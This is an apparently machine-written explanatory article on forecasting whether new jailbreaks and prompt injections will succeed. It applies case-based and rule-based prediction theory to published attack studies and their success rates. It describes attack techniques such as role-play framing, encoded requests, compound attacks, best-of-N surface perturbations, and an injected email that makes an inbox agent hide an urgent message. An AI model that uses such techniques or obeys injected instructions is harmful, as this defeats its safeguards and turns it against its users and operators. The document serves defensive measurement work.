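# Predicting whether new jailbreaks and prompt injections will succeed from past attacks

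## What is predicted, and what counts as a new attack

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, to refuse certain requests, such as help with fraud or weapons. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get such help anyway, for instance by presenting the request as part of a role-play. A prompt injection is a set of instructions that makes a model act against its user or its operator (the company that built a product on the model). New jailbreaks and injections keep appearing, and a model's defenders have to judge each new one from a record of older ones.

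There are two ways to predict whether a new attempt will succeed. Case-based prediction estimates the outcome from the outcomes of past attempts, giving more weight to those that resemble the new one. Rule-based prediction applies a general statement about which kinds of attempt succeed, even if no similar attempt is on record.

### Attacks and defences

*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safety training, from injections, which subvert the application and may ask for something harmless. For example, suppose a bot summarises whatever text a customer gives it. Somebody adds a line to the text asking for one particular word, and the bot prints that word instead of a summary. Nobody got dangerous help, so no safety training failed, but the bot stopped doing its operator's task.

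An injection is direct when the attacker types it into the conversation and indirect when it is in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page. Entrants in the public contest that *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes could try both. The terms "injection" and "jailbreak" do not have settled meanings. Meta's detector PromptGuard labels the two separately, but its developers told Jacob and colleagues that its "jailbreak" label is closer to what Jacob's team calls an injection.

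Most attacks have two parts, which *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) calls the exploit and the payload. The exploit is the text meant to defeat the safeguard, and the payload is the harmful request it carries. In the role-play case, the fictional frame is the exploit and the question inside it is the payload. The same split works for agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that triages a user's inbox and a marketing email that tells it to mark an urgent message as read. Hiding the urgent message is the payload, and whatever persuades the assistant to follow the email's instruction is the exploit. Attacks that share a technique form a family, even if their payloads differ.

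Defenders can use a guardrail, which is a separate filter that screens a model's inputs or outputs, or a probe, which is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while it reads a prompt. A judge is the person or model that reads the response of the model under attack, called the target model, and decides whether the attacker got what they wanted. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge scores as successes.

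### Three different predictions

A defender who looks at a new input might want to know any of these:

- Is it an attack?
- Is it unlike the attacks on record?
- Will it succeed against this target model?

It is easy to run them together, since one classifier score can seem to speak to all three. But they come apart in practice.

Most attacks fail, so knowing that an input is an attack is not enough to predict that it will succeed. In a contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models from late 2025, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024) assembled 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 attack methods and trained probes to tell the successful ones from the failures. A perfect attack detector couldn't do this, because it would flag all 10,800. In the defence designed by Piet and colleagues,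 the blocking detector must stop successful jailbreaks but may label failed attempts either way, while a second system, an "active monitor", looks specifically for attacks that succeed.

A harmful request can succeed without an exploit. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that harmful requests from a standard test set, with no attack added, often succeed on older models and sometimes on newer ones, possibly because current safety policies no longer forbid some of them.

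Whether an attack is new is a separate question from whether it succeeds. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) study only novelty. They compare a stream of incoming attack prompts with each known source, meaning an attack method applied to a particular target model, and raise an alarm only when even the best-matching source fails to explain the recent prompts. A switch from one known source to another should not trigger the alarm. The alarm cannot depend on an attack's outcome, which doesn't exist yet when the prompt arrives, so it may flag a technique that never works. Familiar techniques can also work very well. One of Kirch and colleagues' 35 methods, all built from published work, succeeded more than 90% of the time against a Mistral model.

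Against a small Llama model, the best of the same 35 methods had a 14% success rate. That gap is why the question about success has to specify a target. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example, with 60 harmful requests per condition. An attack that uses automated search to build a suffix for the request succeeded 8.3% of the time on a Llama model and 76.7% of the time on a Qwen model, so no property of the technique alone can predict both rates.

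### How new is new?

Researchers use "unseen attack" for very different things. From weak to strong, roughly, an attack can be new in these ways:

1. **New payload.** A known exploit carries a request that the record does not contain. Piet and colleagues concentrate on "universal" jailbreaks, whose exploits people reuse in just this way.
2. **New variant of a known technique.** Someone rewords or reformats the exploit. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 successful submissions that were near-copies of a single template, spread over 21 scenarios and nine models.
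3. **New family.** The technique itself is missing from the record. Kirch and colleagues imitate this by taking the ten most successful methods and leaving out one at a time; Qian and colleagues do the same with eleven.
4. **New dataset.** Other people collected the attacks, with other payloads, other formatting and often another judge.
5. **Later period.** The attacks come from after the record closed. Piet and colleagues train a detector on the first month of a ten-month collection and test it on the rest.
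6. **New target model.** The attack meets a model on which nobody has tried it. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, test this across 380 pairs of models.

The order is only approximate, and a grade further down the list does not always include the ones above it. Jacob and colleagues, for example, use different datasets for training and testing, with ten linking phrases for the injections in one half and eleven different ones in the other. But the same four injection strategies appear in both halves, so their test has new datasets and new variants but largely familiar families. Attacks from a later month can likewise be mostly recycled. A new target model differs from the other kinds of novelty because the text of the attack can be identical to a recorded one, with only the outcome unknown.

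A test item can also be less new than any grade on the list. In a random split of Kirch and colleagues' data, every method and nearly every payload can appear in both the training and test sets, so a test item may be new only in its combination of method and payload. A probe could reach high accuracy on such a split just by learning which of the 35 methods usually work.

### What counts as a success

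Predicting whether an attack will succeed requires a record of past attacks labeled by whether they succeeded, and those labels depend on choices that papers often mention only briefly.

One is the number of responses. Models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt can fail nine times and work the tenth. If a prompt succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) apply this formula to a published comparison in which one method had 392 tries per request and its rival had one. At $p = 0.01$, 392 tries give a 98% chance of at least one success. The reported success rates were 89% and 31%, but they can't show which method is stronger because they measure success over different numbers of tries.

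In a simpler check, they took 160 supposedly harmful requests from another study, left them unchanged, and sampled 50 responses to each from a Llama 2 model at a very random setting. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests, compared with the 31% that the original study reported for this model with one response per request. The rate was this high partly because some of the requests were never harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

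Angell and colleagues measure a prompt's "strength" separately from its "success". They sample ten responses to each prompt, and a judge scores each response from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). Strength is the mean of the ten scores. Success is based on the maximum, and the prompt counts as successful if that is 0.5 or above. If nine responses score 0 and one scores 0.9, the prompt's strength is only 0.09, but it still counts as a success. Which label is right depends on whether the attacker can retry. Someone with unlimited access to a chatbot cares about the maximum. An injection in an email may be read only once, so the mean matters more there.

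An attack that succeeds once may also fail when repeated. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had succeeded in their contest, many failed on the same model they had first broken. Entrants in the contest saw the model's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 of 271,588 attempts. The overall success rate of 3.2% counts the unsubmitted attempts as failures, although they were never judged. Among submitted attempts, the rate is 12.8%.

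The judge matters at least as much. The crudest judges look for stock refusal phrases and score everything else as a success, so evasive or useless answers pass. Other judges are language models that read the response. Dziemian and colleagues used two judges in most scenarios, one to check whether the agent took the harmful action and one to check whether its visible reply hid that. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also passed the second check, so its official rate is 8.5%. A defender who cares about the action, hidden or not, would want the 16% figure.

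Model judges also make plain mistakes, and studies disagree on how many. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* reports that the HarmBench classifier, which labelled Kirch and colleagues' attempts, agreed with human labels 82% of the time in one setting and 90% in another. A second judge, ShieldLM, agreed 69% and 79% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which collected 6,642 human labels on responses to five kinds of attack, found much worse performance. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would score 50%, the HarmBench classifier's scores ranged from 45% on a Llama model's answers to plain harmful requests to 58% on a Gemma model's.

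The selection of responses probably explains much of this gap. The team paid for human labels only on responses that another automatic judge had already labeled harmful, which excluded the obvious refusals that any judge gets right. "Near chance" therefore describes accuracy on the hard cases. These are also the cases that end up in a record of successes, and errors on them can change which attack looks best. In one of the team's comparisons, an attack that samples very many responses had the highest success rate before the team corrected for false positives and the lowest afterward.

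Judge errors do not cancel out when one compares models, either. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected success rate as

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the true rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly passes. In their example two models both have $\alpha = 0.5$, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. If the TPR and FPR are 0.9 and 0.3 on one model but 0.76 and 0.16 on the other, the measured rates come out at 60% and 46%. A predictor that learns from such labels would learn a difference between the models that isn't there.

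### Scoring a predictor

A predictor usually outputs a score, and someone picks a threshold above which to act. Recall is the share of attacks (or of successful attacks, if the predictor is meant to identify those) that score above the threshold. When the question is whether an input is an attack, the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that score above the threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate.

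AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random positive gets a higher score than a random negative, so 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is guessing, and anything below 0.5 means the scores rank backwards. Angell and colleagues use it to measure how well a prompt's strength on one model predicts its success on another, so the positives are the prompts that succeed on the second model. A high AUROC for telling attacks from harmless inputs is no evidence of a high AUROC for telling successful attacks from failed ones.

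AUROC can mislead even when used for its intended purpose, because a defender works at one threshold, typically one with very few false alarms. On Jacob and colleagues' test data, PromptGuard has an AUROC of 0.874 and another detector, InjecGuard, has 0.765. At a false positive rate of 1%, however, InjecGuard catches 20% of the injections and PromptGuard catches 13%.

AUROC also doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. Among attempts that a calibrated predictor scores at 30%, about 30% succeed. Halving all of that predictor's scores would make them too low but wouldn't change their ranking, so the AUROC would stay the same. Earlier work cited in *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that guardrail models tend to be overconfident, and that jailbreak attacks make this worse.

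None of these figures gives the share of flags that are real attacks, because that depends on how common attacks are. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector has 90% recall at a 1% false positive rate. Out of a million inputs, it flags 900 of the 1,000 attacks and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless inputs, so about 8% of its 10,890 flags are real attacks.

Jacob and colleagues therefore push for much lower false positive rates. Their best detector catches 65% of injections at a false positive rate of 0.1%, so under the same assumption about 40% of its flags would be real attacks. These figures count all attacks, though most attacks fail. If 3% of the 900 attacks in the example would have worked, roughly the rate in Dziemian and colleagues' contest, then 27 of the 10,890 flags stopped an attack that would otherwise have succeeded.

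## How predicting by similarity differs from predicting by rule

The theory behind both methods comes mostly from economics, where forecasters often face events without an exact precedent. *Cognitive Foundations of Probability* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 2002) describes a physician whose new patient resembles some of her earlier patients but matches none of them. Before she can count how often a treatment worked on similar patients, she has to decide which patients are similar. Likewise, a defender has to decide which past attacks resemble a new jailbreak before counting how often they succeeded.

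### Averaging over similar cases

The theory began as a model of decisions. In Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), a person judges an option by adding up how well it turned out in past cases, weighting each case by its similarity to the present problem. Gilboa and Schmeidler (2003) extended the idea to prediction in *Inductive Inference*. Every past case lends some support to each possible outcome, and the predictor ranks the outcomes by total support. They showed that anyone whose rankings meet a few mild consistency requirements ranks outcomes as if by such a sum.

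For a numerical forecast, Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2006), in *Empirical Similarity*, use a weighted average:

$$p(x) = \frac{\sum_i s(x,x_i)\,y_i}{\sum_i s(x,x_i)}$$

Here $x$ describes the new attempt and $x_i$ describes past attempt $i$. The outcome $y_i$ is 1 if past attempt $i$ succeeded and 0 if it failed. The similarity measure $s$ gives a positive number for each pair of attempts, so $p(x)$ is the share of past attempts that succeeded, with those more similar to the new attempt counting for more.

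If $s$ is the same for every pair, the formula gives the overall success rate. If $s$ is 1 for identical attempts and 0 for all others, it gives the success rate of exact repeats. Neither extreme helps much in predicting new attacks, because the overall rate is the same for every new attempt and exact repeats are rare.

*Similarity-Based Approaches to Natural Language Processing* (Lee, 1997) cites an estimate that even with 350 million words of English on record, about 14% of the three-word sequences in a fresh sample would be new. Estimating from counts alone gives each of these sequences a probability of zero. Lee's method instead uses evidence from similar words, so a phrase containing "nominees" raises the estimate for the same phrase with "candidates". Compared with standard methods, this reduced perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by more than 20% on rare events.

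Now suppose that a new attempt uses role-play to ask for help with fraud, and that the record contains four attempts against the same model:

| Past attempt | Outcome | Similarity by topic | Similarity by technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fraud, translated into another language | failed | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B: identity theft, translated into another language | failed | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| C: weapons, role-play | succeeded | 0.3 | 0.9 |
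| D: explosives, role-play | succeeded | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If the defender compares topics, the forecast is

$$\frac{0.9\cdot 0+0.8\cdot 0+0.3\cdot 1+0.2\cdot 1}{0.9+0.8+0.3+0.2}=\frac{0.5}{2.2}\approx 23\%.$$

The forecast depends only on the ratios between the similarities. Dividing all four by 100 would leave it at 23%, even though no recorded attack would then look much like the new attempt. The same forecast can therefore come from close matches or very weak ones, and the defender has to check the total similarity to tell which.

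### Similar in what respect?

The defender can also apply the formula by comparing techniques instead of topics, which gives $1.7/1.9$, or about 89%. This changes the forecast from probable failure to probable success, even though the record is the same.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972) that calling two things similar means almost nothing until one specifies in what respects they are similar and how much each respect counts.

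Goodman argued that we can't avoid choosing which properties matter by counting all the properties that two things share. If every set of things counts as a property, and there are $n$ things in the world, then any two of them belong together to exactly $2^{n-2}$ sets. In a world with only four attempts, A, B, C and D, the attempts A and B share four sets: {A, B}, {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, B, C, D}. Every other pair also shares four, so by this count everything is equally similar to everything else.

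Some properties seem to matter more than others when comparing attacks. A jailbreak's technique, for example, probably matters more than the day of the week on which someone sent it. But as Goodman pointed out, the judgment about which properties matter has to come from outside the similarity measure, and "technique matters more than topic" is already close to a rule about how models fail. A defender can still predict from past cases by choosing the properties in advance and then testing the forecasts. Resemblance to earlier failed attacks is not enough by itself to predict that a new attack will fail.

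People make this mistake too. Voskoglou and Salem (2014), in *Analogy-Based and Case-Based Reasoning*, review experiments on how people reuse old solutions. They distinguish a problem's surface features, such as the objects in it, from its structure, the relations that determine the solution. Novices mostly notice the surface features, so they borrow solutions from problems that are only superficially similar.

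Predicting by similarity can also miss a useful past case that looks different on the surface. In one experiment that Voskoglou and Salem describe, people had to work out how to destroy a tumor with rays without harming the tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumor. Only 10% of people found it without help. Among those who had first read about a general who splits an army along several roads to a fortress, 30% did, and the figure rose to 70% when they got a hint to use the story. Most people had the story in memory but didn't retrieve it without the hint, because its subject was so different from the tumor problem.

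### Learning the measure from past outcomes

*Empirical Similarity* proposes choosing the measure that best fits the record. Each attempt becomes a list of numbers, one per feature, and the distance between two attempts is

$$d_w(x,x')=\sqrt{\sum_j w_j\,(x_j-x'_j)^2},\qquad s(x,x')=e^{-d_w(x,x')}.$$

The weight $w_j$ controls how much feature $j$ counts when comparing two attempts. The feature has no effect if its weight is zero, while a high weight means that a difference in that feature alone is enough to make the attempts dissimilar.

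To find the weights, one forecasts each recorded outcome from the cases before it, or from all the other cases if the record has no natural order. One then chooses the weights that make the actual outcomes most probable. If each outcome is either success or failure, the probability of success is $F(z)$, where $z$ is the weighted average and $F$ is an increasing function such as a logistic curve. The worked example uses $z$ itself as the probability. To check whether a feature matters at all, one can test whether its weight differs from zero.

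In the table, attempts A and B are alike in both topic and technique, so either measure of similarity correctly forecasts A's failure from B's. C and D are also alike in both. These four attempts therefore give almost no reason to prefer one measure over the other, however carefully one fits the weights. Comparing the measures requires attempts that combine one pair's topic with the other pair's technique, such as a weapons request in translation. The new attempt, which combines role-play with fraud, is the first of this kind, so the two forecasts for it are far apart.

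A large record can have the same weakness. Kirch and colleagues' 10,800 attempts come from only 35 attack methods, so the sample size for learning which features make a technique work is closer to 35 than to 10,800.

Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2012), in *On the Definition of Objective Probabilities by Empirical Similarity*, suggest that forecasts made with a fitted similarity measure could serve as a definition of objective probability. Fitting removes the subjective choice of weights, but somebody still has to decide which features to record. If the recorded features include topic and length but not technique, fitting cannot give technique any weight.

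### What a rule contains

A predictive rule has a condition, a predicted outcome, a record of accuracy and a penalty for complexity. For example, the condition might be that an attempt uses role-play, and the predicted outcome might be success. If role-play worked in 6 of 10 earlier trials, the forecast for a new role-play attempt is a 60% chance of success.

The rule's forecast is far from the technique-based average of 89% because the rule uses the ten earlier trials, while the average uses the four attempts in the table. Both records are small. With 6 successes in 10 independent trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%.

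The penalty is there because a complicated enough rule can fit any record. A "rule" that lists every past attempt with its outcome is perfectly accurate and useless for anything new. Gilboa and Schmeidler (2010), in *Simplicity and likelihood*, show that under certain consistency conditions a reasoner ranks theories by

$$\text{score}(a)=w(a)+\sum_i \log \Pr(y_i\mid a),$$

where the sum measures how probable theory $a$ made the recorded outcomes, and $w(a)$ is a fixed constant that one can interpret as the theory's simplicity. Two standard tools for choosing statistical models have this form. The Akaike information criterion charges a theory for each parameter, and the minimum description length criterion charges it for the length of its shortest description.

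Suppose five of the ten role-play trials asked about fraud, with four successes, and five asked about weapons, with two. A more complex rule would predict 80% for fraud and 40% for weapons. It fits better than the plain 60% rule, with a log-likelihood of −5.87 against −6.73, but it estimates two rates instead of one. If we subtract 1 point for each estimated rate, the complex rule scores −7.87 and the plain rule −7.73, so we keep the plain rule and its 60% forecast. Now suppose ten more trials turn out exactly the same way. The scores become −13.73 for the complex rule and −14.46 for the plain one, and the forecast for a fraud request rises to 80%. The complex rule now scores higher, although it would not on either batch alone, because its advantage in fit grows with more data while the penalty stays fixed.

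Goodman's objection has a counterpart for rules. In *Analogies and Theories*, Gayer and Gilboa (2012) cite Goodman's 1955 argument that a theory's simplicity depends on the language used to state it. A defender who has a single word for "role-play about fraud" can state a rule about that class as briefly as a rule about role-play in general. Gayer and Gilboa also note a result by Ray Solomonoff that limits how much the choice of language can matter in a suitable model, so the problem may be less serious than it sounds. But predicting by similarity and predicting by rule both start from someone's choice of categories.

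### What each method assumes

Predicting by similarity works only if similar inputs have similar outcomes. According to *Empirical Similarity*, the weighted average should forecast reasonably well if outcomes vary smoothly with the features and the record contains many cases spread evenly over them. For attacks on language models, the outcome has to be the probability of success, because the same prompt can fail once and work the next time. A rule doesn't require smoothness, because it can put a sharp boundary anywhere, for example by predicting failure for every input that a guardrail blocks. But the attempts that meet the rule's condition must have similar chances of success, or at least the mix of such attempts must stay the same.

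The similarity measure also has to give weight to the features that affect whether an attack succeeds, as the jump from 23% to 89% shows. A rule's condition has to pick out these features too. If success depends on technique, a rule based on topic would be as misleading as a similarity measure based on topic. One practical advantage of a rule is that its condition is explicit, which makes it easier to dispute than a learned similarity measure with hundreds of weights.

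The recorded cases also have to be representative of future attempts. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, a record of submitted attempts alone would have shown a success rate four times the rate in a record of all attempts. A rule's accuracy figure would have the same bias. A rule with a good explanation behind it could still be right about which of two attacks is more likely to work, but it couldn't give a reliable percentage.

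Near-copies can distort the average because it counts each one as a separate case. Ten more near-copies of attempt C would raise the topic-based forecast from 23% to 67%, even though they would add no new topic or technique. A rule that counts attempts has the same problem, and the defender can reduce it in both methods by merging near-copies first. Attackers make prediction harder because they choose what to try next and have reason to try attacks where the record has few cases.

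Finally, when a developer retrains the target model, the outcomes of attacks on the old version may no longer apply, whether the defender compares new attacks with them or uses them to support a rule. A rule that has held across many models is less affected, because the evidence for it doesn't come from a single version.

When predicting from cases, the usual remedy is to give older cases less weight. *Dynamics of Inductive Inference in a Unified Framework* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2011) multiplies each case's similarity by a decay factor for every period that has passed. With a factor of 0.9 per month, a year-old case keeps about 28% of its weight.

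Discounting older cases helps after a sudden change, as new cases gradually replace them, but it doesn't help enough with a steady trend. Suppose a technique's success rate falls from 50% to 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over five versions of a model. Any weighted average of those figures is at least 10%, so the forecast for the sixth version can't go below that, while a rule that extends the line gives 0%. *Empirical Similarity* traces this limit to an assumption called the combination axiom, under which two separate sets of cases that each make one outcome more likely than another must also do so when combined. The axiom fails for a trend because the decline is visible only when versions are compared.

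### When to rely on cases and when on rules

*Dynamics of Inductive Inference in a Unified Framework* represents both methods in one model, in which a reasoner holds many weighted conjectures. A case-based conjecture links two attempts, for example by predicting that a new attempt will turn out as a particular earlier one did. A rule-based conjecture covers every attempt that meets a condition. The reasoner discards any conjecture that an outcome has contradicted, adds up the weights of the remaining applicable conjectures for each outcome, and predicts the outcome with the larger total.

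In this model, a rule makes firm predictions, so a single counterexample eliminates it. A case-based conjecture makes only one prediction, and every new attempt brings new comparisons with past attempts. The reasoner therefore relies on rules as long as some simple rule has no counterexamples, and on past cases otherwise.

The economists point out that people can switch back and forth between cases and rules even if the outcomes are random. A run of identical outcomes suggests a rule, the rule eventually fails, the reasoner goes back to cases, and then another run suggests another rule. Defenders could fall into this cycle too. If 35 techniques each have an even chance of success and somebody tries each one five times, on average about one technique (35/32) will succeed all five times by luck.

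The same paper also shows that a reasoner who tries to assign a probability to every complete sequence of outcomes can end up relying mostly on comparisons with past cases. This happens when the reasoner knows little about the process and spreads belief evenly over the sequences. After 20 attempts that could each succeed or fail, only about one in a million of the original sequences is still possible, and the total weight on complete sequences has shrunk accordingly. The weight on comparisons with past cases shrinks much more slowly. The result need not hold for a reasoner who knows enough about the process to put most of the weight on a few sequences from the start and be right.

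Gayer and Gilboa ask how a reasoner will predict in the long run when outcomes don't depend on anyone's predictions. If some computer program could calculate each outcome from the history before it, a reasoner who gives every such program some weight ends up relying on rules. If no program could, the reasoner may rely mostly on past cases. They compare this to weather forecasting, where good models exist for tomorrow but forecasts for a day next year mostly use past averages.

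This is hard to apply directly to jailbreaks. The theorem is about an endless sequence, and a defender with a few hundred attempts can't tell which of the two situations they are in. Its rules also make exact predictions, and because outcomes vary from one try to the next, nearly any exact rule about jailbreaks would eventually be wrong, even if it captured a strong regularity.

*Theories and Cases in Decisions under Uncertainty* (Gilboa, Minardi and Samuelson, 2020) allows rules that give probabilities, which fits language models better. The support for an outcome is the total similarity between the new case and the past cases in which that outcome occurred, plus the probability that the reasoner's theories give it. The forecast probability of an outcome is its support divided by the total support for all outcomes.

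In the worked example, suppose the similarities by topic add up and the 60% rule is the only theory, with a weight of 1. Success gets $0.5+0.6=1.1$ and failure gets $1.7+0.4=2.1$, so the combined forecast is $1.1/3.2$, or about 34%. If every past attempt were 100 times less similar, the combined forecast would be 59%, close to the rule's 60%, while the plain average would still be 23%. The combined forecast seems better here, because a defender should fall back on general knowledge when nothing on record resembles the new attack. The 34% depends on how heavily the reasoner weighs rules against cases, which the economists treat partly as a personal trait, so another reasoner could reasonably reach a different forecast.

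Surprise makes cases count for more, which is the opposite of novelty's effect. After each outcome, the reasoner multiplies every theory's weight by the probability it gave to that outcome, so an outcome with a low probability under every theory reduces all their weights. In the paper's example, a market analyst had to predict how the US stock market would reopen after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The analyst looked at how it had moved after similar attacks, above all Pearl Harbor, and predicted a fall of 7%, which proved quite accurate.

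These two effects can leave a defender with little basis for prediction. If an attack from a new family succeeds against a model when every rule implied it would probably fail, the rules become less credible, but the defender has only one relevant case to use instead.

None of this theory specifies which weights a defender should use. *Dynamics of Inductive Inference in a Unified Framework* considers choosing them by past performance or to minimize regret, and finds that neither approach predicts effectively without further knowledge of the problem. For jailbreaks, that knowledge has to come from experiments on models.

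### Where trained classifiers fit

The distinction between the methods is useful, but they overlap. The 60% rule is a weighted average with a crude similarity measure. If earlier attempts that used role-play get a similarity of 1 and all others get 0, the formula gives 6 out of 10. A fitted similarity measure also includes general rules. For example, a near-zero weight on topic means that topic barely helps predict whether an attack succeeds.

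Some systems deliberately combine similarity and rules. *Integrating Case Based And Rule Based Reasoning* (Dutta and Bonissone, 1990) describes a program for analysing corporate takeovers and explains how each method can support the other. Stored cases can cover the exceptions to a rule, and rules can select the similarity measure that suits the question. In the paper's example from US competition law, official guidelines classify a market as highly concentrated above a numerical threshold, but the judge who ruled against Mobil's bid for Marathon in 1981 also referred to two similar earlier cases.

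A trained classifier combines them less visibly. Logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds, predicts success with probability

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+w\cdot x)}},$$

where $x$ lists the features of the new attempt, $w$ holds one weight per feature and $b$ is a constant. Once training ends, the developer can delete every past case and keep only $w$ and $b$. A positive weight on role-play then reads like a rule: role-play makes success more likely.

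But those weights are built out of cases. If training starts with all weights at zero, each step adds a multiple of each past example's features to $w$. The multiple is $y_i-p_i$ times a small constant, where $p_i$ is the current forecast for that example, so it is positive for successes and negative for failures. The final weights are therefore a sum $w=\sum_i \alpha_i x_i$, and the score of a new attempt is

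$$b+w\cdot x=b+\sum_i \alpha_i\,(x_i\cdot x).$$

The product $x_i\cdot x$ is large when past attempt $i$ and the new attempt have the same strong features, so it works as a similarity measure. Past successes that resemble the new attempt raise its score, and past failures that resemble it lower the score. We can describe the same classifier either as a rule about features or as a comparison with every case in the training set.

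Unlike the weighted average, this classifier can extrapolate. If success rates fall from one model version to the next and the version number is among the features, the forecast for the next version can be lower than any rate on record. This helps if the trend continues, but can make the forecast too low if success rates stop falling.

Whether a predictor uses cases or rules matters less than whether what it has learned carries over to attacks outside the record. A probe that has only learned which of Kirch and colleagues' 35 methods usually work can't help predict whether a 36th will, but one that has learned some internal sign that the model is about to comply might work on any method.

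## General rules about how models fail, and what they predicted

A rule like "role-play works 60% of the time" only summarises past trials. Researchers have also proposed rules that explain why attacks succeed, and these explanations might still apply when the attack or the model is new. The best-tested candidates concern weaknesses in safety training, the difference in ability between attacker and target, the effect of repeated attempts, and the average success of each attack family.

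### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed that jailbreaks exploit two weaknesses. The first, *competing objectives*, arises because developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests. A prompt can make refusing conflict with the other two aims, for instance by demanding a style of answer in which a refusal would be out of place. The second, *mismatched generalization*, arises because pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text, covers far more than safety training does. For example, a model may learn to read an obscure encoding in pretraining but never be trained to refuse harmful requests written in it.

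Both ideas let researchers predict whether an attack will work before anyone tries it. If an attack works through competing objectives, removing the part that creates the conflict should make it fail. If it works through mismatched generalization, it should succeed only on models that can read the unusual input. Wei's team tested these predictions on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, all released in early 2023. They tried 30 methods, most of them built from the two ideas, on 32 harmful requests and labelled the responses by hand.

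The first prediction held on GPT-4. An attack that dictates how the answer begins succeeded on 22% of the 32 requests, and on 6% when the team replaced the dictated opening with a neutral greeting. An attack that rules out the usual wording of a refusal succeeded on 25%, and on none when the team inverted its instructions. These are differences of five and eight successes, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. On Claude, the first attack failed on every request in both versions.

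The second prediction also held, as the bottom row of this table of Wei and colleagues' results shows:

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular role-play prompt | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Encoded request | 3% | 34% | 38% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't read the encoding. The team labelled 91% of its responses "unclear", and it also failed on a harmless request in the same encoding. GPT-4 could read it, so the more capable model had a weakness that its predecessor lacked.

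The top row is harder to explain with the rule. Wei and colleagues count this role-play prompt as a case of competing objectives, but it never worked on Claude, which was trained on competing objectives like every other model. They are probably right that it failed because Anthropic had trained Claude against harmful role-play, since Claude refused even a harmless request framed the same way. If so, that specific fact about Claude's training predicted the outcome, and the general rule didn't. A different role-play prompt from the same website failed on every request with both GPT-4 and Claude.

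The rule did better at predicting that some attack would work. For each of the 32 requests, at least one method succeeded against GPT-4 and at least one against Claude. The strongest combination of techniques succeeded on 94% of requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude. On 317 further requests, which the team had not looked at while designing the attacks, the rates were 93% and 87%. The second set is a fair test of new requests but not of new techniques, because the attacks were the same.

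### Could a result refute the rule?

The two weaknesses could explain any outcome afterwards. If an encoded request succeeds, we can say that safety training missed that encoding, and if it fails, we can say that safety training covered the encoding or that the model couldn't read it.

The harmless control request removes part of this freedom, because it shows whether the model can read the input, regardless of whether the attack works. Nobody outside the developer can make the equivalent check on safety training, since the training data is private. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves them with only "indirect confirmation" of their hypotheses. Competing objectives has a similar gap, because no one had measured how much weight each objective has in the model, and one would need to know that to predict whether a prompt will make other objectives override safety.

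So a comparison between attacks can show that the rule is wrong, but the rule makes no numerical forecasts to check. If the neutral greeting had worked as well as the original opening, that would have counted against competing objectives, but it worked less well. The rule gives no reason to expect 22% rather than 60%, and it doesn't rank two attacks that both create a conflict.

A vulnerability-centred survey, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025), still describes the two weaknesses as "a prominent hypothesis" and considers the reasons for safeguard failures poorly understood. It tries to refine the hypothesis by sorting jailbreaks by the language domains that a model's training covered. This could make mismatched generalization much easier to test, since a defender could list the domains that training didn't cover and then attack the model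 in them. The defender would still need to know what the safety training contained.

Evidence about later models is thin. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses compound attacks to test mismatched generalization. The hypothesis is that techniques a model resists individually can succeed together, because the combination is further from anything in safety training. Wei and colleagues' results already included an example. On Claude, the dictated opening succeeded on 0% of requests, the ban on refusal wording on 16% and the encoding on 38%, but an attack combining all three succeeded on 66%. A defender could take this as a warning that testing each technique separately understates the risk, but it doesn't show which combinations to worry about.

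*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) provides indirect evidence on the next generation of models. The attack makes random surface changes to a harmful request, such as odd capitalisation, and tries new variants until one works. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single attempt with the unmodified request succeeded 0.6% of the time. With up to 10,000 variants per request, the attack succeeded on 78% of requests to that model and 89% of requests to GPT-4o.

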